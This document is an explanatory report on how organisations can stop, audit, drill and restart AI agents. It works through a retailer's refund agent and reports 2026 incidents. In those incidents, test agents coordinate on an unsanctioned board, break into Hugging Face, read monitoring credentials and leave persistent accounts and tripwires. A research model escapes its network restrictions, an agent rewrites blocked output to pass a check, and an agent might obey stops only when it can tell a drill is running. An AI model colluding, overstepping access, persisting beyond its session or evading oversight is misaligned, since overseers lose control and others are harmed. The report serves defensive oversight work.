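The July attack on Hugging Face began during OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking skills, and several companies had to respond. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents shared an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt work for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. The sequence of events below comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report, with times in UTC.

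| Date | What happened | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and responders linked it to the hacking test | OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over a shared software store, which had failed the night before | OpenAI took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed with a rebuilt store | OpenAI |
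| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 16 July | The attack became public | Hugging Face disclosed it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked whether the attack had affected its own data | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI's responders investigated |
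| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders began stopping the test runs | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence and found that they were probably investigating the same attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI's role became public | OpenAI disclosed it |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the family of models mainly responsible, then found and stopped one more version | OpenAI |

OpenAI missed its first chance to stop the test when its staff received an alert on 27 June and decided to let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or didn't act on. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, and such an alert might not have led staff to stop the test,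 just as the June alert didn't.

On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stopped run. Agents completed their assigned hacking challenge three minutes before the responders began. During those hours, agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. That supports the worry about a single control point, because agents that can reach the monitoring tool may be able to interfere with it.

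Hugging Face's contribution to ending the attack is hard to measure. Wijk and colleagues report that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they had identified, and that activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. They didn't examine OpenAI's response, so the account of it comes from the company, though CrowdStrike helped validate key findings.

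### What OpenAI couldn't stop from inside

Even if OpenAI had used a perfect internal control to stop every agent on the evening of 11 July, the stolen Hugging Face credentials would still have worked until Hugging Face replaced them. By the end of the attack, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They had also stored files in an outside company's service, using one of its customers' accounts. OpenAI had to work with others to remove those files, and stopping the agents could not have undone the downloads.

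Some effects also outlasted the agents that caused them. Wijk and colleagues describe tripwires that sent information back to the message board after an agent's run ended. After the runs began to stop on 19 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas the models had used for messages. A control that only ends processes would have left all of these in place. The model version that OpenAI found on 29 July also shows that a company needs a complete list of what is running before it can say everything has stopped.

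Hugging Face could act because its controls didn't depend on OpenAI. It didn't need OpenAI's permission or the attacker's name. This is good evidence for Perez's view that a system needs stops in several places, controlled by different firms.

The separation may also have caused a delay. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July but didn't connect their investigations until the 20th. By then, OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. If the companies had compared records at their first contact, they might have made the connection sooner.

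### One authority table and a separate backup

The retailer can keep the gate for ordinary stops and add a backup that doesn't depend on it. The payment company is well placed to provide one. It could agree to suspend all of the retailer's automated refunds when an authorised person calls or presses a button on the payment company's website. This would stop every agent that pays refunds, but the backup does only one thing and works even if the gate has crashed.

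The same authority table should cover both controls. If the gate hasn't confirmed a stop within, say, 30 seconds, the operator may use the backup without first asking anyone or making a record entry. Once the refunds have stopped, she or the payment company reports when she used the backup and why, and that report goes into the record the gate uses.

The backup is only as good as its independence, so the retailer should look for anything the two controls share.

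| What they might share | How one fault could disable both | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The login system | The operator can't sign in to either | Give the backup its own login and keep spare codes offline |
| The cloud company | An outage takes down both | Run the backup at the payment company |
| An administrator | One stolen password opens both | Give control of the backup to someone else |
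| The office network | The operator can reach neither from home | Keep a phone number that works without the network |
| Maintenance | The same team neglects both, as a plant might | Have another team check the backup |

This arrangement handles a crashed or overloaded gate well. If a thief takes over the gate, the payment company must also be able to revoke the gate's payment key. If the gate silently lets refunds through, the backup helps only once somebody notices. That is a reason to keep a separate count based on the bank balance.

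When the gate restarts, it should hold all refunds until it has read any stop placed through the backup. Otherwise a colleague may see the refund agent listed as running and ask the payment company to lift the suspension.

Salem's operators used a working backup on 22 February and then restarted the reactor with the automatic system still broken. The retailer should therefore treat every use of its backup as a sign that the gate may have failed, and keep the agents stopped until someone has found out whether it did.

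OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the events of July. It is building company-wide tools to halt tests by type of workload, agent or task, and it recommends several independent controls for each security objective. Its riskiest tests now run behind two separate layers of network restrictions. Most of this was new or unfinished when OpenAI described it in August, so it doesn't yet show whether the controls work.

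### The NCSC's advice

The NCSC published its advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody intended. Infosecurity Magazine reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) lists the advice's main themes as limiting what agents can reach, monitoring them and keeping the ability to shut them down.

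The NCSC wants organisations to first ask how much autonomy an agent needs and how it might fail, then log its actions so that each one is tied to a particular system or user. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, they should also be able to "pull the plug" quickly if an agent behaves unexpectedly.

The NCSC's advice on separating an agent from the systems that support it is the most useful for a company worried about its gate. The retailer can apply it by putting the backup where neither the agent nor the gate's administrator can reach it.

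### Guarding the stop against misuse

Anyone who can stop every agent can do a lot of damage by stopping them when nothing is wrong. If pausing each of the retailer's forty agents costs £50 a minute, pausing them all costs £2,000 a minute. A thief who used one stolen password to pause them all for half an hour would cost the retailer £60,000.

The retailer could require two people to approve any wide stop, so that one stolen password wouldn't be enough to trigger one. But if a stolen payment key is costing the retailer £10,000 a minute and the second person takes five minutes to answer, the delay costs £50,000.

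The retailer would do better to let one authorised member of the security team pause everything at once, and have a second person review the pause within five minutes. A false pause would then cost about £10,000, and a justified pause wouldn't be delayed. If no reviewer answers, the agents should stay paused while the gate alerts more people. The retailer can require advance approval from two people only for measures that are slow to reverse, such as shutting down all forty agents or permanently closing their accounts.

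Lifting a wide stop should also require two people, because a thief who wants to keep stealing refunds needs the agents running. Changing the gate's software should require two people as well, since someone who can do that alone can get around every other rule.

The phone line to the payment company also needs protection, so that a prankster who knows the number can't stop the retailer's refunds. The payment company might ask callers for a code that the retailer keeps offline. Restarting the refunds should require more, such as confirmation from two named people whom the payment company calls back on numbers agreed beforehand.

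Penalties can deter deliberate misuse. Perez notes that using a railway emergency system without reasonable cause is an offence punishable by a fine. The retailer can discipline staff who abuse the stop, but it should make clear that an honest mistake carries no penalty. Otherwise the night clerk who sees a card receive its eleventh refund may leave the problem until morning.

### Should a broken gate stop the agents?

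If the gate stops responding, the retailer can let its agents continue without it or hold their actions until it recovers. Pausing the refund agent during a one-hour outage costs £3,000. The agent has five real faults a year in the earlier example, so the chance that one starts in a given hour is about 1 in 1,750. Even if a fault cost £2,000 a minute for the full hour, the average loss from letting the agent run would be about £70, so on these figures it should keep running.

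But the calculation is based on the gate's failure and the agent's fault being unrelated. An agent that floods the gate with retries may cause both, and a thief may disable the gate in order to use the agent. If more than 2.5% of hour-long gate failures coincide with an agent fault of the same length, pausing the agent is cheaper. When the gate first stops responding, the retailer usually can't tell whether the failure coincides with such a fault.

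The gate's design is another reason to let refunds stop when it fails. The gate holds the payment key, so refunds stop automatically if it crashes. To keep them going, the retailer would have to store a second key somewhere else, and an agent or a thief could use that key to bypass the gate even when it was working. Delaying refunds for an hour is better than taking that risk.

Other agents need different defaults.

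| Agent | What should happen when the gate stops answering |
|---|---|
| Pays refunds | Hold the refunds but keep answering customers' questions |
| Looks up orders | Keep running, because it changes nothing |
| Emails customers | Save the emails for later |
| Blocks stolen cards | Keep blocking cards, but leave unblocking them to a person |

The agent that blocks stolen cards needs a permission that works without the gate. That permission should cover only blocking, so that a faulty agent could at worst use it to inconvenience some customers.

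Hardware can also be made to stop by default. Perez describes proposals for processors that keep working only while someone periodically renews their authorisation. If the renewals end, the processors stop, and no stop command has to reach them. Perez cautions that this approach depends on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence. It would also be far too broad for a retailer, because the processors running its model probably serve many other customers.

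The retailer can apply the same idea to its payment key. If the key expires after 15 minutes unless the payment company renews it, a thief who copies it can use it for at most 15 minutes once the renewals stop. At £60 every ten seconds, the loss in that time would be at most £5,400. But a program that renews the key every 15 minutes without checking anything gives no protection, so the payment company might refuse to renew it when refunds exceed an agreed total.

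OpenAI is working on a similar default, in which its systems would automatically end a test if staff don't answer an urgent alert within a short time. That suits a test, which someone can usually run again, but an automatic shutdown would be dangerous in a hospital, where patients may depend on the system.

Perez would therefore require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain minimum services, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments, while their AI is stopped. The retailer's minimum might be two clerks who pay urgent refunds by hand. At 90 seconds per refund, they could handle 80 an hour between them, provided they can look up orders and reach the payment company without using the gate or any of the agents.

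## Recording interventions, testing the stop and restarting

While the agent is stopped and two clerks pay the urgent refunds by hand, someone has to work out which customers the agent paid twice and whether it was stopped soon enough. They need a record of the intervention to do both. The retailer will also need that record to decide whether to restart the agent.

### One record for people and triggers

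The gate should record every intervention in the same format, whether a person or a trigger ordered it. If operators and triggers had separate logs, a reviewer could easily miss that an operator had lifted a pause a minute before a trigger imposed it again. The table shows two entries for the refund agent from different nights.

| Field | Automatic pause | Manual shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Command number | 4126 | 4391 |
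| Sign of trouble | 21 refunds in ten minutes, at 00:04:10 | A clerk's report at 02:10:00 that the refund agent and the loyalty agent were both paying customers twice |
| Person or rule | The refund-rate trigger | A security analyst, by name |
| Rule version | Version 3 of the trigger | Version 5 of the shutdown procedure |
| Authority used | A trigger may pause one agent | The security team may shut down agents that share a fault |
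| Command | Pause every copy of the refund agent | Shut down every copy of both agents |
| Time ordered | 00:04:10 | 02:21:30 |
| Time effective | 00:04:12 | 02:21:31 for new actions; the last process ended at 02:26:05 |
| Actions in progress | Three refunds | 14 refunds |
| Outcome | All three paid. The operator traced the surge to a product recall, raised the limit for the day and lifted the pause at 00:16:12 | Nine paid, three cancelled, two left for a clerk to check. Both agents remain shut down |

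The entry should record the rule version because the retailer will change its limits. Someone who reads in March that 21 refunds triggered a pause in December needs to know that the limit was 20 at the time. The entry should also name the analyst, because "security team" wouldn't show whether the person who ordered the shutdown had the authority to order it.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a record omits a field that a rule depends on, it can't show whether the agent followed that rule, however many events it contains. Suppose the retailer requires approval for refunds above £300 but doesn't log approvals. Millions of refund entries still won't show whether the agent had approval for the large refunds.

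The record should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent whose email fails a policy check. The agent rewrites the email, and a person approves the second version. A log of only the sent email would hide the possibility that the agent was working around the check. The gate should therefore record each refund it refuses as well as each one it releases.

A later entry with the same command number records the outcome of a stop, because the outcome isn't known when the gate carries out the stop. The table above combines such entries. If a review finds an earlier sign of trouble that everyone missed, a new entry records that too, and the original entry stays unchanged.

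### How chained hashes reveal a change

A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. In a chained record, the hash of each entry covers both its own text and the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Suppose the analyst is embarrassed that the shutdown came more than eleven minutes after the clerk's report, so he changes the time of the report from 02:10 to 02:20. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

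| Entry | Hash in the record | Hash computed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 4390 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 4391, with the altered time | a90b | 3f52 |
| 4392 | 51d8 | e604 |

Anyone who recomputes the hashes will see that entry 4391 no longer matches its hash. If the analyst replaces that hash as well, entry 4392 no longer matches its own, and so on to the end of the record.

An analyst who controls the whole record could quickly recompute every later hash. The retailer should therefore send the latest hash to someone else, such as its auditors, every hour and after every stop. A rewritten chain won't match the auditors' copy.

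Nian and colleagues rank record protection at four levels. At the lowest, people can change entries undetected. The second prevents deletion and reordering, the third adds chained hashes, and the fourth adds digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the record without trusting the system that produced it. Even a signed record can be wrong. If the gate's clock is ten minutes slow, the chain will preserve the wrong times, and checking the chain won't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

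### Keeping the record out of reach

In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent with similar access to the retailer's record could delete evidence that something was wrong. The operators also have a motive to change the record, because it shows how quickly they responded.

The retailer's internal audit team, or an outside company, should therefore keep the record under its own account. The gate can add entries but not change or delete them, and operators can only read them. Whoever administers the gate shouldn't also administer the record.

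A detailed record may conflict with privacy law, which limits how much personal data a company may keep. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't solve it. The retailer can partly address it by keeping customers' names and card details in a separate file and putting only an order number in the chained record. It can then delete a customer's details without breaking the chain, although the order number may still count as personal data while anything links it to her.

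If the gate can't write to the record, it should still carry out a stop. It can keep the entry on its own disk and send it later, marked with the time of the event and the time of writing. The operator should also phone a colleague, who notes the time independently.

Refunds and restarts need the opposite rule, because they would otherwise let the agent do more without leaving evidence. The gate might store entries locally for a minute, so that a brief fault doesn't interrupt service, and then hold new refunds until the record is available again. It should reserve some disk space for recording stops, so that an agent retrying a refused refund thousands of times can't fill the disk and prevent a stop from being recorded.

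### What *Auditable Agents* tested

Recording every action before it happens adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that checks each of an agent's tool requests and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. Aegis writes a signed, hash-chained entry for each decision. Over 1,000 consecutive requests, the typical delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 1% of requests took longer than 23.1 milliseconds. The typical delay for Khan's gate is about the same when it saves each decision to disk.

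The same program blocked all 48 attacks the researchers selected, but also 1.2% of 500 harmless requests. If the refund agent's requests resembled those in the test, the program would wrongly block about 12 of a retailer's 1,000 daily refunds. Keeping the record therefore adds little burden, and most of the burden comes from having the same program judge what is dangerous.

Aegis recorded which agent made a request and in which session, but not who or what had asked that agent to act. Suppose a customer service agent passes a complaint to the refund agent, which refunds £600 for a £60 kettle. The record would show the payment, but not whether the refund agent misread the complaint or correctly followed a bad instruction.

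The retailer could include in each request the number of the request that led to it, so that a reviewer can follow the chain back to the customer. This works if every agent passes the number on, but agents from different suppliers may not share a format for it. Nian and colleagues list full attribution as an unsolved problem. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that only 28% of organisations can reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system everywhere they operate.

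Another experiment tested whether an investigator could work out which agent did what after the logs were gone. The method hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes. With four to six agents working together, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text fragments to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, its accuracy at the level of whole agents was only 21% to 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. A company couldn't fairly blame one agent on that evidence. The method also identifies the agent that wrote a text, which may not be the one that sent the payment.

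Nian and colleagues also report a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. These findings are indirect evidence about record-keeping, since a project can have security flaws and still keep good logs. The researchers built all the tools they tested and haven't yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

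Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The events must be relevant to identifying when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and to monitoring it in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

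These articles don't specify a log entry for a stop. A log could probably satisfy Article 12 without showing who ordered an intervention, under what authority or when it took effect. The Act is more precise about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For most of these systems, the log must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result.

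The duty covers only logs under a company's own control, which also leaves a gap. If the model supplier holds half of the evidence and the retailer holds the other half, each can meet its duty without anyone combining the two. Perez found that none of the forty laws and standards surveyed fully sets out what a company must preserve after a stop.

The refund agent probably falls outside these duties. Six months is rather short for a retailer that follows them voluntarily, because by the time a yearly audit found a pattern of double payments, the evidence might be gone. The retailer could keep the full logs for six months and the much smaller record of stops for several years.

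### A stand-down drill

In September a research model at OpenAI found a gap in the internet restrictions on its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. The failure was in the step from alert to stop, which a drill could have exposed beforehand.

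Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this kind of test a stand-down drill. An organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they can't reach any systems and aren't doing anything. The article recommends giving agents no access to systems until they pass the drill.

The retailer could run its drill like this:

1. Build a test environment with the same gate, agents and permissions as the real one, and a dummy payment company that copies the real one's delays.
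2. Give the agents last month's complaints, with customers' details replaced.
3. Wait until the agents are busy, with some refunds half finished, a task scheduled for later and another passed to a second agent.
4. Order a stop by one path and note the time.
5. Search for anything that survived, then reset the environment and try the next path.

The tests should cover a customer's hold, the operator's pause from her phone at home, the automatic pause, the security team's shutdown and the backup call to the payment company. To test the automatic pause, the retailer should feed the agent enough complaints to exceed the limit that triggers it, because a "simulate alarm" button might skip the part that is broken.

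| What to look for | Where to look | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Later actions | The dummy payment company's log, and those of the email and gift card systems | A refund request that arrives after the gate has reported the stop |
| Live credentials | Every key and token the agent held, tried from another machine | A token that works for another hour |
| Surviving processes | Running programs and scheduled jobs on every server the agent could reach | A nightly job that starts the harness again |
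| Work passed on | Other agents' queues and messages | The loyalty agent finishes the refund agent's task |
| Things the agent created | Lists of accounts, files and storage areas | A new account with its own password |

The logs of the receiving systems are better evidence than the gate's own report, because Khan's tests showed that software can report a cancellation while an action continues. Someone should repeat the search the next morning, after any overnight jobs have run. A colleague who wasn't at the drill should then try to reconstruct it from the record alone.

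The retailer should also run all its agents together, because testing them one at a time could miss messages like those OpenAI's agents exchanged in July. It could first stop the refund agent and see whether another agent takes over its queue. It could then stop all forty and look for messages that might restart them.

Some drills should include a second fault, such as a slow response from the payment company or a record that can't accept entries. The retailer should also pause the real agent occasionally, since the test environment may have different keys or settings. A ten-minute pause at a quiet hour would cost £500.

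Retired agents also need a check, because an unused agent can still be dangerous if its payment key works. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), companies have indefinitely paused, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and many of those agents had credentials that nobody removed.

### Four measures

The retailer can judge each stop, whether a drill or a real one, by four measures. The two entries from its record would score as follows.

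| Measure | Definition | Automatic pause | Manual shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response delay | Time from the first sign of trouble until the stop takes effect | 2 seconds | 11 minutes 31 seconds |
| Actions after the stop | Changes the agent begins after the stop has taken effect | None | None |
| Wrongful stop | A review finds that no harm was under way | Yes | No |
| Order reversed | A person lifts or weakens the stop after reviewing it | Yes | No |

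Nearly all of the delay in the manual shutdown came before the analyst gave the order, which the gate then carried out in one second. A company that measures only the time between the order and its effect will miss the slowest part of the shutdown.

OpenAI has since built a central control for its research, Control Room, which illustrates the difference. Each job has its own number, and the software running the models checks with Control Room before it generates output for that job. Control Room stops a job's progress within 35 seconds of receiving the order. But OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity, and staff then have half an hour to rule out a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, the stop would come just over an hour after the activity was detected.

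The effect of a stop also needs a precise definition. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the research program may continue running after Control Room has cut it off from the model. A tool request the model has already made could therefore still go through. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on false alerts. A drill should also cover the failure of the control itself. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that if Control Room breaks down, it blocks all model requests until it recovers, though at first only for research on the most advanced models.

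The retailer should count payments already in progress separately from actions started after the stop. The nine refunds that went through during the shutdown had already passed the gate, so they reflect a slow response. Any new refund after 02:21:31 would mean the gate had failed.

The target for wrongful stops should not be zero. In the earlier example, 95 of the refund agent's 100 alarms each year were false, and pausing for every alarm still cost less than waiting. The retailer should track both the number and cost of wrongful stops, and compare them with the losses that justified stops prevented.

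A stop that was later reversed may still have been justified, because a manager can lift a stop too early. The record should therefore show whether anyone had to stop the agent again soon afterwards. If nobody ever reverses a stop, that could mean either that every stop was right or that nobody reviews them.

None of these measures counts missed stops, because a stop nobody ordered leaves no entry. The retailer has to look for those in customer complaints, its accounts and drills with planted faults. About 4% of the organisations that Cequence Security surveyed first learned of trouble from a customer or an outside partner.

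### What 300 successful drills show

Suppose the retailer runs 300 drills and the stop works every time. If the true chance of failure is p, and the drills are independent, the chance of 300 successes in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

With p at 1%, this comes to 4.9%, so a stop that failed one time in a hundred would pass all 300 drills only about one time in twenty. The retailer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of drills gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

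| Drills without a failure | Failure rate that 95% confidence rules out |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 60 | Above 4.9% |
| 100 | Above 3.0% |
| 300 | Above 1.0% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |

The calculation in the previous section assumed that the gate fails once in every 1,000 uses. To support that figure, the retailer would need about 3,000 drills without a failure. At one drill a week, even 300 would take nearly six years, so software should run most of them, with staff taking part in some.

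The result applies only to the conditions of the drills. If the 300 drills cover five paths equally, each path has had 60, and the limit for any one path is 4.9%. If all the drills took place on weekday afternoons, they give little evidence about a midnight stop. An update to the gate, the harness or the model may make earlier drills irrelevant, so the retailer should repeat at least some of them after each update.

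An agent that evades stops doesn't fail at random, because if it can tell a drill from real work, it might obey the stop in all 300 drills and evade it afterwards. This is another reason to check whether the agent's keys still work after a stop, since it can't use a key that the payment company refuses.

A failed drill is also useful because it reveals a fault the retailer can repair. One failure in 300 drills raises the limit to about 1.6%. After the repair, the count should start again.

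### How ready companies are

Most companies seem unable to stop an agent quickly, but the figures come from firms that sell products to address the problem. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, commissioned a survey of 900 senior technology leaders in the United States and Britain in October 2026. Only 6% could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour, according to Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026). The share who felt "very prepared" for an incident fell from 47% in April to 29%.

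Other vendors' surveys had more optimistic results. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) surveyed heads of security, and Akeyless' *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026) covered the whole response, from detection to repair. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the sample for Cequence Security's survey.

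| Vendor and date | Who answered | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitee, October 2026 | 900 technology leaders | 6% can revoke access within an hour |
| Okta, June 2026 | 306 security executives in six countries | 26% can revoke access within minutes and 55% within hours; 5% can't identify or stop a rogue agent |
| Cequence Security, August 2026 | 202 leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | 32% can detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes automatically; 55% need hours and manual steps |
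| Akeyless, May 2026 | 400 IT and security leaders | 14 hours on average to detect a compromised agent, then nearly a week to contain and repair the damage |

Gravitee's 6% and Okta's 26% can't both describe the same companies, since anyone who can revoke access within minutes can also revoke it within an hour. The samples and questions differ, and Okta's respondents were partly assessing their own work. None of the vendors reports timing an actual revocation. The surveys suggest that many companies need hours, but they don't support a precise figure.

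The results on records vary just as much. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 49% of organisations can audit every action their agents take. Only one in eight of Gravitee's respondents could fully reconstruct what an agent did 30 days earlier. Reconstruction is harder than logging because someone must keep the entries for a month and then connect them.

### Restart as a separate decision

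The retailer can stop an agent on evidence that only suggests harm may be under way, but to restart it the retailer needs evidence that the harm won't resume, which usually takes longer to collect. The retailer should therefore treat the restart as a new decision with its own entry in the record. In Gravitee's survey, 58% of respondents had revoked an agent's access during a live incident, and 17% changed nothing afterwards.

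After a confirmed fault, five conditions should hold before the agent returns to full service:

- Someone has found the cause.
- Someone other than the person who made the repair has checked it.
- Staff have repaired the agent's effects on customers and records, as far as they can.
- A named person has approved the restart.
- The agent has first worked under tighter limits.

Restarting after a false alarm requires much less. If the operator finds that a product recall explains the surge, she can record the reason and lift the pause. Having to meet five conditions after each of the refund agent's 95 false alarms a year would make the automatic pause too burdensome to keep.

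### The return of the Boeing 737 MAX

A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond if the aircraft's software wrongly pushed the nose down, and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The United States then grounded the aircraft for about twenty months, from 13 March 2019 to 18 November 2020.

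Investigators linked both crashes to the same software within weeks of the grounding. Checking the repair took much longer, partly because the checks revealed other faults. In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator found a problem with the flight computer that could delay a pilot's recovery from a dive. Boeing changed the design so that the two flight computers check each other. A later review found wires so close together that a short circuit might move the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose.

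FAA pilots flew the modified aircraft over three days in the summer of 2020. Steve Dickson, the FAA's head and a former airline pilot, flew it in September and signed the order ending the grounding in November. Boeing had repeatedly predicted an earlier return, and in December 2019 the FAA had publicly told the company that its timetable was unrealistic. The retailer's finance manager may be similarly optimistic about the refund agent, so someone else should approve the restart.

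After the order, each aircraft still needed the new software, rerouted wires, a sensor test and a flight without passengers before it could return to service. Pilots needed new training, including time in a simulator. The FAA also inspected each newly built MAX itself instead of delegating the job to Boeing. American Airlines resumed passenger flights on the MAX on 29 December 2020, and the EU's regulator gave its own approval a month later.

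In April 2021 airlines took about a hundred of the aircraft out of service again because of an unrelated electrical fault. Twenty months of checks hadn't shown that everything else worked.

The order of steps in the precedent suits AI agents, but the pace does not. A grounded aircraft that returns too soon can kill hundreds of people, while a refund agent with a daily limit can lose a known amount of money, so the retailer might reasonably finish in two days. However, a model supplier may update the agent's model without involving the retailer, whereas an approved aircraft design stays the same until someone changes it. The approval should therefore name the versions of the model, harness and gate, and lapse when any of them changes.

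### Returning the refund agent to service

Suppose the retailer finds that its refund agent paid customers twice because the harness repeated a step after a network fault. An engineer fixes the harness. A second engineer then recreates the network fault in the test environment and runs the old version, to confirm that it pays twice, before running the new one. Without the first test, a single payment from the new version might only mean that she hadn't recreated the fault properly.

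If nobody can find the cause, the retailer could still restart the agent as long as a control outside it, such as a gate that refuses any second refund on an order, would contain the fault whatever its cause. The named person should record that the cause is unknown, and the tighter limits should stay in place.

Staff need to repair the records before the agent resumes, because it will act on whatever it finds there. Someone also has to clear the agent's queue of complaints the clerks have settled by hand.

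Some effects of an agent's actions can't be undone. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user and removed another customer from a waiting list, then couldn't reverse the removal. A person may be able to restore the customer's place, but not once the class is over. If a customer of the retailer refuses to return the extra £60, the retailer has to write off the money and correct its accounts, but it needn't keep the agent stopped until she pays.

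Developers of AI models have also brought systems back in stages. OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after it behaved in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions and then restored limited access. The Insider reports that OpenAI cut its models off from the internet when it resumed training on 1 October after the chatbot incident. Fable 5 also returned in stages after Anthropic repaired its filter. These accounts come mostly from the companies, and they don't show how well the limits worked.

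The Australian agency advises organisations to increase an agent's autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. The retailer can use the arithmetic from the drills to decide when to give its agent more autonomy. It might start with refunds of up to £60, hold each one for ten minutes and have a clerk check it. If the old fault affected at least one refund in a hundred, 300 correct refunds in a row would be good evidence that the repair worked. At 20 refunds an hour, that would take 15 hours.

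If the fault appeared only during network failures, 300 refunds on a good connection would show very little. The retailer should cause a few brief network failures while the clerk is still checking every payment. After that, the named person might raise the limit to £100 and remove the ten-minute hold. Each increase needs her approval and an entry in the record, but a trigger may restore the earlier limits at any time without her approval.
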